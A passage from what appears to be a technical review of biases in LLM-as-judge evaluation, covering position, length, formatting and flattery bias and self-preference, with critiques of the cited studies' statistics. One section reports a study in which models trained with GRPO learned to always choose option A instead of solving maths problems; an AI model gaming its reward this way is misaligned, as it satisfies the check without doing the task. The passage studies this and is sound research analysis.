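| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 0.094 | 8.8% | 0.916 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 0.988 |
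| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 0.992 |

Newer judges usually have less position bias. The 11 released since August 2025 have an average lean of 0.036, compared with 0.064 for the 10 older ones. But the lean of OpenAI's main models rose from 0.045 for GPT-4o to 0.053 for GPT-4.1 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4.

Some of the published leans are larger than the formula allows. Qwen 3 8B's lean of 0.192 would, without ties, require a flip rate of at least 38%, but its flip rate was 19%. Norman and colleagues may have reported $|a-b|$ without halving it, or ties may have distorted the figures. A failure to halve would leave the ranking unchanged, but ties could make a judge look biased just because it called many of them.

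The improvement since 2023 is also smaller than it looks, because the 2023 figures come from near-identical answers, while MT-Bench includes many pairs in which one answer is clearly better. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which is harder, and Llama 3.3 70B's rate was 8% on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench. But harder questions don't make every judge more sensitive to order. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 3.8% on MT-Bench to 2.2% on JudgeBench, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 3.5% to 2.0%.

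A judge's position bias on one task poorly predicts its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested judges on summaries, the same model's verdict changed with the order of the summaries on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first in both orders on only one. GPT-5.4, by contrast, had one of the larger biases on MT-Bench but was the only one of eight judges without a clear bias in either condition of *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers.

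### Repeatable and biased

A judge can give almost the same verdicts when a test is repeated and still be position-biased, because the repeat keeps the answers in the same order. A judge that always chose the second answer would have a repeatability of 100%, but swapping the answers would change the winner of every pair.

When Shi and colleagues put the same DevBench question to Llama-4-Scout three times, its most common verdict accounted for 98% of its replies on average. But it chose the same answer in both orders on only 12% of pairs, and nearly always favoured the second position. On MT-Bench, it chose the same answer in both orders on 79% of pairs and showed almost no preference for either position.

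Running a judge twice with the answers in the same order, then comparing the result with what happens when they are swapped, helps separate noise from position bias. By a rough calculation from Norman and colleagues' figures, two same-order runs of Qwen 3 8B disagree on about 1% of items, so position must account for nearly all of the 19% of verdicts that flip after a swap. Two same-order runs of Minimax M2.7 disagree on about 11% of items, so well over half of its 18% flip rate is probably noise. This fits its small lean towards one position.

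### Random order turns the bias into noise

Position bias does much less damage to training labels if the order of the answers is random. Suppose a judge deciding on content alone would prefer answer A with probability $q$, but lets position decide in a fraction $f$ of cases. Random order puts A in the favoured position half the time, so

$$P(\text{label favours A}) = (1-f)\,q+\frac{f}{2} = \frac12+(1-f)\left(q-\frac12\right)$$

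The preference shrinks towards 50% by the factor $1-f$ but keeps its direction as long as $f$ is below 1. If $q$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.3, A wins 71% of labels instead of 80%. The result is the same whether the judge favours the first position or the second.

Averaging over both orders also preserves the direction of the judge's preference if position influences the choice without determining it. Suppose A's quality advantage, in log-odds, is $s$, and the favoured position adds $c$. Then the judge chooses A with probability $\sigma(s+c)$ when A is in the favoured position and $\sigma(s-c)$ when it is not, and their average is above one half exactly when $s$ is positive.

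A judge that chooses by position in a fraction $f$ of cases in effect flips $f/2$ of its labels at random. *ROPO* (2024) proves that, in DPO, random label flips at a rate $\eta$ below one half shrink the optimal model's preferences towards 50% by the factor $1-2\eta$. With $\eta=f/2$, this factor is again $1-f$.

If a judge sees each pair in a single random order, a developer needs about $1/(1-f)^2$ times as many labels as with an unbiased judge to establish the direction of a close preference, where $f$ is the share of pairs on which the judge would choose the same position in both orders. That is about twice as many labels when $f$ is 0.3 and four times as many when it is 0.5. In the RLAIF experiments of Lee and colleagues, $f$ was 18% for the largest labelling model and 56% for the smallest, so the largest would have needed about one and a half times as many labels and the smallest about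 five times as many. Lee and colleagues avoided most of this increase by averaging the results from both orders.

Training can tolerate a good deal of random error. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a model trained using DPO with 10% of the labels flipped at random beat the larger PaLM 2-L on 83% of planning tasks. With 30% flipped, which corresponds to an $f$ of 0.6, it still won 80%. Before preference training, it had won 48%.

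The trained model also cannot learn the position preference itself, because a reward model scores one answer at a time and the policy writes its answer without knowing where it will appear in a comparison. But $f$ varies between questions. If it is higher for writing than for maths, as the 2023 results suggest, the labels carry a weaker signal about writing. The trained model may then improve less at writing, even though no individual preference has changed direction.

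### When the order isn't random

The result no longer holds if one kind of answer appears in the favoured position more often than the other. If A is in that position in a fraction $\pi$ of comparisons, its share of the labels is $(1-f)q+f\pi$. Suppose the judge would choose A on content only 40% of the time ($q=0.4$) and $f$ is 0.3. With random order, A gets 43% of the labels, so B is still ahead. If A is always in the favoured position, it gets 58% and wrongly comes out ahead, and collecting more labels makes this wrong result look more certain.

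*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) points out that in RLAIF both answers normally come from the same model, so the order can't favour one source over the other. Position bias is a greater risk when a dataset pairs answers from different models. It is also a greater risk when a script sorts answers by length or by an earlier score before the judge sees them, because a judge that favours the first position will then favour whatever the script puts first.

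A fixed order is less harmful when every answer being compared gets the same advantage. Suppose a developer compares each of the policy's attempts with one reference answer and always puts the policy's attempt first. All the attempts benefit from the judge's bias towards the first answer, and GRPO rewards each attempt only relative to the others. The bias can still weaken the training signal, because a judge that picks the first answer regardless of content won't distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

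Scoring one answer at a time doesn't remove order effects either, because the rubric's order can also affect the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings made with a fixed rubric order and with a balanced one. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the smallest average bias, the two rankings had different top answers on 21% to 38% of prompts.

A model can learn a position preference directly if it sees the options in order during training, as a model trained to be a pairwise judge does. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* by using GRPO to train models on multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but a model could get the same reward by always choosing A as by solving the problem.

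When Mishra and colleagues shuffled the options in a later test, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time, and its accuracy was 31%, close to chance. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B also favored A on general-knowledge questions, choosing it 77% of the time, compared with 27% after training with shuffled options. The researchers then gave the affected models 200 more training steps with shuffled options, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions.

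## Bias towards length, formatting and flattery

Random order turns position bias into noise because each answer is equally likely to appear first. Length, formatting and flattery are features of the answer itself, so swapping the order doesn't remove the judge's bias towards them. If answer A's quality advantage in log-odds is $s$ and its extra length adds $c$, the judge chooses A with probability $\sigma(s+c)$ in either position, and averaging the two orders leaves $c$ in place. A policy trained on the judge's feedback can also learn to write longer answers.

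These biases are harder to measure than position bias. Swapping two answers changes only their order, but a longer answer usually differs from a shorter one in other ways, and is often better because it covers more. Suppose the longer answer is the better one in 65% of pairs. A judge that always picks the better answer will pick the longer one 65% of the time, so its verdicts will correlate with length even though it doesn't use length as a criterion. Conversely, if the long answers in a sample mostly ramble, a judge's bias towards length and its penalty for rambling can cancel out, leaving a correlation close to zero.

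### Counterfactual pairs

Researchers get around this by writing two versions of the same answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. A judge that prefers one version is then responding to that feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such counterfactual pairs for five features. They illustrate them with a question about the health benefits of regular exercise:

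| Feature | Plain version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three benefits in ten words | The same three benefits in 41 words |
| Lists | One sentence naming three benefits | "1) Better heart health, 2) Stronger bones, 3) Mood elevation" |
| Jargon | "healthy blood pressure and body weight" | "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "BMI normalization" |
| Flattery | "multiple health benefits as shown by research" | "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" |
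| Vagueness | Exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes | Exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being" |

The method, known as RATE, rewrites each answer twice. For length it works like this:

1. GPT-4o answers the question.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to make it longer, with instructions to change nothing else.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the long version to make it shorter, again with instructions to change nothing else.
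4. The judge compares the long version from step 2 with the short version from step 3.

Step 3 is needed, even though the original answer was already short, because a model that rewrites a text to make it longer also changes the wording in small ways that a judge may like or dislike. If the original answer scores $u$, the extra length adds $\tau$, and the rewriter's other changes add $\delta$, then comparing the long version with the original gives $(u+\tau+\delta)-u=\tau+\delta$, which mixes the two effects. Comparing the long version with the second rewrite gives $(u+\tau+\delta)-(u+\delta)=\tau$. This isolates the effect of length only if the rewriter's other changes have about the same effect after one pass as after two.

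The features still overlap. The 41-word answer on exercise also adds information, by recommending at least 30 minutes a day and mentioning cortisol, and phrases such as "muscular fortification" come close to jargon. The paper's example of a vague answer, about research on clarification questions, is also a series of headed items. The prompt that the paper prints for removing lists is a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is probably an error in the appendix, but if Bharadwaj and colleagues used that prompt, some of the plain versions may have kept their lists.

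### How often people and models chose the altered answer

Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 pairs for each feature. They took the questions for length, lists and jargon from Chatbot Arena. For flattery, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used research questions about language processing, where vagueness is clearly a flaw.

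Three people rated each pair and could call a tie. Most raters were paid crowd workers in the United States and Britain, but the researchers rated the vagueness pairs themselves because judging them required expert knowledge. Because the researchers knew what the study was testing, the human figures for vagueness are less trustworthy than the rest.

The models included three judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and four reward models trained on Skywork, a large public collection of preference labels. The researchers measured how often each model chose the altered answer and how often it disagreed with the majority of the three raters.

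The reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models also chose the vague answer in about 61% of pairs, far more often than the human raters did. Disagreement with the human majority averaged 39.4% over the five features. This figure seems to cover only the reward models, because the paper also uses it as the baseline for retraining them.

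The judges differed most from people on length and vagueness, but they also preferred flattery much more, choosing the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The flattery was mild, since GPT-4o's instructions were to agree with the user more but not to be "over the top". If effects add up in log-odds, as in the Bradley–Terry model, an 80% preference for flattery is an advantage of about 1.4. A plain answer that would win 80% of the time on its merits would then only break even against a flattering one.

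The reward models didn't share this bias. They chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, though they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of flattery pairs. Since models and people chose flattery at similar rates, the disagreements must have gone in both directions about equally often, which makes them noise rather than bias.

Much of that noise probably came from the human raters. The paper scores a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people voting by coin toss would be unanimous a quarter of the time, for an average score of 75%. The raters scored 71.9% on length and 74.1% on flattery, so they agreed on individual pairs no more than they would have by chance. Three other people would often have produced a different majority, so no model could reliably match it. Agreement was higher for jargon (77.3%), lists (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%).

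The comparison of overall rates is more reliable, because noise in individual votes mostly averages out over 100 pairs. The sampling error on each human rate is about five percentage points, far less than the 25 to 35 point gap on flattery. The order of the responses may have contributed to that gap, since the paper doesn't describe a test in which the judges saw each pair in both orders.

### Preferences that people share

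Human raters also respond to surface features. The reward models chose the answer with a list or similar structure 89.5% of the time, and people did so at about the same rate. The models and people disagreed on only 12.6% of these pairs. A judge that favors lists this strongly therefore matches these raters' preferences, and correcting the bias would reduce its agreement with them.

People seem to favor lists less strongly in ordinary preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork collection, whose labels they treat as human choices. When only one answer in a pair had a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. The preference was probably weaker because the answers also differed in other ways, which sometimes mattered more.

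Ordinary preference data can suggest that people slightly like jargon when they dislike it. When only one answer in a Skywork pair contained jargon, it was the chosen answer 54.4% of the time. But when jargon was the main difference between two versions of an answer, people chose the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. A likely explanation is that experts use more technical terms, and raters value the expertise enough to put up with the terms. A reward model trained on data like Skywork's can easily learn to reward the terms rather than the expertise.

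The correlations fit this explanation. On the counterfactual pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices as of people's, but the difference in sign matters more, because it means that on average people tended slightly to choose against features that the reward model favored.

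### Do judges still favour longer answers?

In 2023, Saito and colleagues found that language models favoured longer answers when labelling preferences. Three years later, Norman and colleagues found almost no such bias in any of their 21 judges. They correlated each judge's verdicts on MT-Bench with the difference in length between the two answers, and the correlations ranged from 0.0004 for Minimax M2.7 to 0.0103 for GPT-4o-mini. They advise developers to stop giving length bias prominence when checking pairwise judges, but caution that they used only one prompt and don't claim that the bias has disappeared.

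These correlations are suspiciously small. Even if length had no influence, chance would typically move a correlation about 0.02 away from zero with 2,391 comparisons. All 21 judges' correlations are closer to zero than that, and most are below 0.005. The judges rated the same answers, so their chance errors are related, but it would still be a remarkable coincidence for all of them to be so close to zero.

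A mistake in combining the two answer orders could explain it. Suppose answer A has 300 words, answer B has 100, and the judge chooses A in both orders:

| Order | Length of first answer minus second | Winner by position | Winner by answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | +200 | First (+1) | A (+1) |
| B first | −200 | Second (−1) | A (+1) |

Pooling the two orders is harmless if the researcher records both the length difference and the winner by position, because both change sign when the answers are swapped, so the correlation is unchanged. But if the researcher records the length difference by position and the winner by answer, the two rows for a pair cancel out unless the winner changes after the swap. If A wins both times, for example, its win is recorded once with a length difference of +200 and once with −200. Even a judge that always chose the longer answer would therefore get a correlation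 of zero.

Norman and colleagues don't say in their main text how they combined the orders, so this is only a possible explanation, but it would produce numbers much like theirs. A similar mix-up affected another paper titled *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), which at first measured length bias by the slot an answer appeared in, although the longer answer wasn't always in the same slot. The revised paper uses the actual lengths, which changes the results considerably. It still includes a sentence from the earlier analysis stating that every judge prefers concise answers, which contradicts the paper's tables.

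Soumik tested five judges on pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other. The short answers averaged 64 words and the long ones 178. The padding was meant to add no new facts, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share on which it chose the shorter one. A judge that chose the longer answer on 72% of pairs and the shorter one on 28% would score +0.44.

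A judge might still choose a longer answer because it seems more thorough. To test whether the judges could recognise answers that really were more complete, Soumik cut 25 full answers to about 40% of their length. A careful judge and one that simply prefers longer answers should both choose the full version in this test, but only the careful judge should be indifferent to padding.

All five judges were also in Norman and colleagues' study:

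| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Padding score (Soumik) | Chose the full answer over the cut one (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | 100% |

Soumik concludes that length bias differs between judges and that Claude Sonnet 4 prefers shorter answers. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is weak. With only 50 pairs, the standard error on a padding score can be as high as 0.14, so the scores of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o are compatible with no bias. The scores of Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be due to chance. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer that was meant to be expanded was also shorter than the original.

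The two studies measured different things, so both results could be right. MT-Bench contains many pairs with a clear winner. A judge may ignore length on those pairs but rely on it when the answers are otherwise equal, as judges do with position. In that case, Soumik's measure would be more relevant to AI feedback, where the two answers are often close in quality. But the correlations are implausibly small, so they are poor evidence that length bias has gone away.

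The prompt also matters. GPT-4o's padding score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 when Soumik told it to reason step by step before giving a verdict. Norman and colleagues mostly switched off built-in reasoning, so even a sound measurement from their setup might not apply to a judge that reasons first.

### Formatting

Soumik found that formatting had a larger effect than length on four of the five judges and about the same effect on the fifth, Llama 3.3 70B. The judges compared answers in plain prose with versions that had the same content in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. Each judge received every pair in both orders. On the same scale as the padding scores, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

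The preference was strongest for maths and factual questions and weakest for creative writing. Claude Sonnet 4 scored +1.00 on maths, choosing the formatted answer every time, and 0.00 on creative writing. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing (−0.45). Each score is rough because it comes from only ten pairs. Headings and lists probably make a technical answer easier to follow, so some of the preference may reflect a real advantage.

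Soumik tested this with two human readers, who compared the formatted and plain versions of 30 answers and chose the formatted version 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the five model judges chose it more often than the readers did: Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83% and Llama 3.3 70B 73%. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time.

The human figure is unreliable, however, because one of the two readers was Soumik and the two agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. Soumik excluded the votes of a third volunteer, who clicked "Response 1" for all 30 pairs.

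The figure also conflicts with the much larger sample in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, where crowd workers chose structured answers about nine times in ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% is 40 points above the rate for Soumik's two readers but only about 8 points above the rate for the crowd workers. The questions differed, and Soumik's set included creative writing, where formatting helps least. Judges strongly prefer formatted answers, but the two studies don't establish how much of that preference is bias and how much is shared with people.

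### Starting from disagreements with people

The studies of padding, markdown and flattery all began with features that the researchers already suspected. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a preprint from researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, instead begins with cases where judges and people disagree, and searches them for features that might explain why. It then rewrites answers from cases where the judge and people agree, adding one of these features, and counts how often the judge's verdict changes.

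According to EconoTimes (2026), in *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the search covered 1,830 cases from five public datasets in which the human raters were unanimous and the judge disagreed with them. These are the average reversal rates for the five features:

| Feature added by the rewrite | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
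| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

With GPT-4o as the judge, rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 39.4% of verdicts. In separate tests, changing an answer's length reversed 36.6%.

Using unanimous human votes avoids much of the noise that affected the length and flattery pairs in the earlier study. But any rewrite would cause some reversals, even if it added no particular feature. The 7.9% for narrative structure is a rough upper limit on how common these are, so rewriting alone can't explain most of the effect of lists. The rest could come from real content, because an answer rewritten as a comprehensive list may cover more points. A reversal is also an error only if people would have kept their original choice, and in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, people and reward models agreed more closely on lists than on any other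 feature.

In Soumik's tests, GPT-4o had almost no preference for length or formatting, but in *Auditing the Judge* these features often changed its verdict. One possible reason is that longer answers sometimes gain and sometimes lose, which would change many verdicts but keep the average preference near zero, just as position bias can cause many flips with little overall lean. The rewrites in *Auditing the Judge* may also have changed more than Soumik's did, since a comprehensive list is more than the same text with bullet points. Either way, GPT-4o's low scores in Soumik's tests don't show that its verdicts are independent of length and formatting.

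### Stronger and newer judges

Bharadwaj and colleagues and Soumik tested judges released in 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared Qwen3 judges of different sizes, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. They found that stronger judges had less length bias but still had some. Upgrading didn't always improve a judge. The only robust gain between neighbouring models in either family was from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B.

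A model's general ability does not reliably predict whether it has these biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for twelve biases, including length and flattery, and found that even strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of them. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in October that Google also warns companies that judges can favour longer answers and give too much weight to grammar or formatting.

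## Bias towards the judge's own answers and those of related models

Self-preference is the part of a judge's preference for its own answers that their quality doesn't justify. A good model should often choose its own answer, because that answer is often better. If a judge chooses its own answer on 70 questions out of 100, and its answers were better on exactly those 70, it has made no mistakes. Measuring self-preference therefore requires an independent judgment of which answer is better, which early studies often lacked. Showing each pair in both orders doesn't correct for self-preference, just as it doesn't correct for length bias.

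### Unearned credit and unrecognized merit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the bias into two parts. Let $A$ be the share of questions on which the judge's own answer really is better than its rival, and $S$ the share on which the judge votes for itself. Let $m$ be how often it chooses its own answer when that answer is better, and $u$ how often it does so when that answer is worse. Then

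$$\text{bias} = S - A = \underbrace{(1-A)\,u}_{\text{unearned credit}} \;-\; \underbrace{A\,(1-m)}_{\text{unrecognized merit}}$$

Suppose the judge's answer is better on 60 of 100 questions. The judge chooses its own answer on 54 of those 60 (90%) and on 16 of the other 40 (40%). That is 70 times in all, so $S$ is 0.70 and the bias is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. The judge makes 22 mistakes, 16 in its own favour and 6 against it, but the bias reflects only the difference of 10.

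Under this formula, noise can also easily look like self-preference. A judge that chooses at random has $m = u = 0.5$, so its bias is $0.5 - A$. It appears to favour its own answers by 20 points if they are better only 30% of the time, and the other model's answers by 20 points if its own are better 70% of the time. A judge that always chose the first answer would get the same scores once the researchers averaged over both orders.

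### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng offered an early explanation in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries of news articles, the more it favoured them. This correlation could have other causes. For example, a model that writes unusually good summaries might recognise them easily and also be right to prefer them.

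Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, objected that this earlier work had no comparison with human evaluators, and made one using votes from Chatbot Arena. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see the objects around the user. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4, as the judge, preferred its own.

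The measure is how often the judge agrees with people when they chose its own answer, minus how often it agrees when they chose the other one. People chose GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them (94.5%). They chose the other answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 118 (42.5%). The difference, 0.52, was the largest among the eight judges.

However, the formula above gives a bias of only 0.02 on the same votes. GPT-4 voted for its own answer in 2,012 of the 2,238 pairs, and people voted for it in 1,960. The score of 0.52 is so much higher because GPT-4 rarely lost, and many of its few losses may have been noise in the human votes. If most people preferred GPT-4's answer in 95% of pairs, and one vote in ten went against the majority, GPT-4 would win 86% of votes, close to the 88% in the data. An unbiased judge that always picked the majority's choice would then match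 99% of GPT-4's wins but only 32% of its losses, for a score of 0.67. A score of 0.52 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 favoured itself.

Wataoka and colleagues' more lasting contribution is their explanation, which doesn't require a model to recognise anything. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gives the $t$-th of $n$ tokens probability $p_t$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t\right)$$

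Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. A text whose every token had a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for it, because it wrote them by picking likely tokens. If judges favour predictable text in general, they will favour their own text and anything else that reads like it.

Wataoka and colleagues tested on six open models whether judges favor their own answers because those answers have lower perplexity. Most of the models gave higher ratings to answers with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. For most of the models, when answers had similar perplexity, it made little difference whether the judge had written them. But one of the four, oasst-pythia-12b, tended to underrate its own answers, which the explanation doesn't predict. The researchers also couldn't obtain perplexities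 for GPT-4, the model whose bias they most wanted to explain.

### Independent verdicts on quality

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced single human votes with the majority verdict of a panel of three models that were not under test: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Its score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them. This is the bias in the formula above, with the panel deciding $A$.

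The panel's verdicts sometimes changed whether a judge appeared to favor itself. Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B, Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, and the panel gave Qwen 54.5%. The panel's figure suggests that Qwen slightly underrated itself, whereas the two models' figures alone would suggest mild self-preference. The panel only roughly approximates human judgment. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, it gave the larger one 66% of wins and human annotators gave it 63%, but the two sets of verdicts matched on just 74 pairs.

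Chen and colleagues found that small models were far more biased towards their own answers than larger ones. The bias was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B. They concluded that developers should use larger models as judges, and suggested that these can assess quality more fairly.

Style explained part of the bias. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, the bias of the untuned Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The bias was also smaller when the two models were trained on the same data. The standard chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B favoured themselves by 6.1 and 7.6 points, while versions that Chen and colleagues trained from the same base models on one shared dataset did so by 2.1 and 1.1 points. Both results fit the familiarity explanation, under which a judge should favour itself less when the two models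 write alike.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Choosing by coin flip would also produce a bias of 41.7 points if the model's answers were better only about 8% of the time. Roytburg and colleagues designed a test to separate this kind of error from real self-preference. It uses only questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, so every vote for the judge's own answer was a mistake.

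1. The judge compares its own worse answer with the reference answer, in both orders, and the researchers record the average probability of a vote for its own.
2. The researchers find an answer to the same question from another model that also lost to the reference.
3. The judge compares that answer with the same reference, again in both orders.
4. The researchers subtract the second probability from the first and average over all questions.

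If a judge gives its own wrong answer to a maths problem a 48% chance of being the better one, and another model's wrong answer a 46% chance, only 2 points are self-preference. The other 46 reflect the judge's difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones on that problem, whoever wrote them.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way, covering nine datasets and 16 models. Their abstract and main text describe the result very differently. According to the abstract, 51% of earlier findings remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which seems to mean that these findings contain nearly all of the bias. The main text attributes the same 89.6% to the judges' uncertainty, which would leave about a tenth for self-preference.

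The results table, which supports the main text, lists 54 combinations of judge and dataset, of which 28 (52%) show significant self-preference after the swap. Excluding the four combinations on news summaries, the measured self-preference falls by 89.6% on average. These judges chose their own worse answers 39% of the time on average, only about 5 points more often than they chose other models' worse answers. The paper also reports that 44% of experiments show no bias or a negative one, but the table shows this for 21 of 54, or 39%.

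Most of what earlier studies measured was therefore general error. Still, the remainder averages about 10 points in the 28 significant cases, and it is concentrated in the more capable judges. The table below gives the results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, with Llama 3.1 70B as the reference. The answers and quality labels come from Chen and colleagues' data.

| Qwen2.5 judge | Chose its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
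|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 35.8% | 3.3 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge chose its own answer half the time when that answer was worse, and it chose other models' worse answers just as often, so its apparent bias was close to random guessing. The 32B judge made less than half as many of these mistakes, but over half of those it made were specific to its own answers. Chen and colleagues were right that larger judges give themselves fewer undeserved wins, but their score couldn't show that the reason for those wins changes with size.

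The same pattern appears on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the excess grows from 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B to 19.3 for Qwen2.5-72B. Some of this growth may come from differences in answer quality, because a large model's losing answer is often nearly right or well argued, while the answer swapped in may come from a weaker model and be plainly bad. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only answers from models of similar accuracy, and separately by using only answers with the same error, and got results that were consistent with the main ones but less precise. They acknowledge that the problem is harder to rule out on open-ended tasks, where an answer can be worse in many ways.

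On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, the effect reversed, and GPT-4 chose its own worse summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' worse summaries. The summaries that replaced GPT-4's came from newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better. The result therefore weakens the original finding but doesn't establish that GPT-4 is biased against its own summaries.

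When a judge labels training data, the errors it would make in favour of any model's wrong answer act as noise. Only the additional errors it makes in favour of its own wrong answers can bias the labels towards its own writing.

### Capable judges that favour themselves or others

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, examined pairs of answers of roughly equal quality rather than mistakes. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 questions, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged equal pairs that included its own answer. A vote for itself counted only if it chose its own answer in both presentation orders. The baseline was how often the same judge chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written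 both answers.

Eight judges in the study favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three had no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, choosing its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for other models' answers, choosing its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%.

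Yang and colleagues also gave each judge 100 pairs in which one answer was much better. Thirteen judges picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Six of those favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8, and three were in between. Being able to recognise good answers evidently didn't prevent bias in either direction. But the results show little about how bias changes with ability among these 13 judges, because their scores ranged only from 81% to 87% and each has a standard error of nearly 4 points. Comparing two DeepSeek releases is more useful. Both scored 82%, but DeepSeek-V3-0324 favoured itself by 2 points and the later V3.2 by 23.

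Subtracting the baseline can't remove general preferences for a style or a length, as the researchers maintain it does, because of how they define the baseline. It covers all ordered pairs of other models' answers, so each answer in a pair serves once as the designated one. If the judge prefers answer X to answer Y in both orders, that adds one success when X is the designated answer and none when Y is. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict is consistent, regardless of which styles it prefers. A judge that favors lists and writes many of them will score as self-preferring, and one that writes in a style it rates poorly will score as biased against its own answers.

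GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which answers were of "equal quality". Three human experts agreed with the equal or unequal label on 79.8% of pairs in a set of deliberately close cases. The breakdown by type of question is also unreliable. It lists a bias of 0.34 to 0.54 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking on three types that make up 86% of the questions, which is inconsistent with the model's overall figure of 0.124.

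Roytburg and colleagues used different judges and a different method, and their results also suggest that a developer can't assume a stronger judge is more neutral. Yang and colleagues add that a judge may be biased against its own answers, so the average bias across many judges can be close to zero even when individual judges have large biases.

### Labels that name the author

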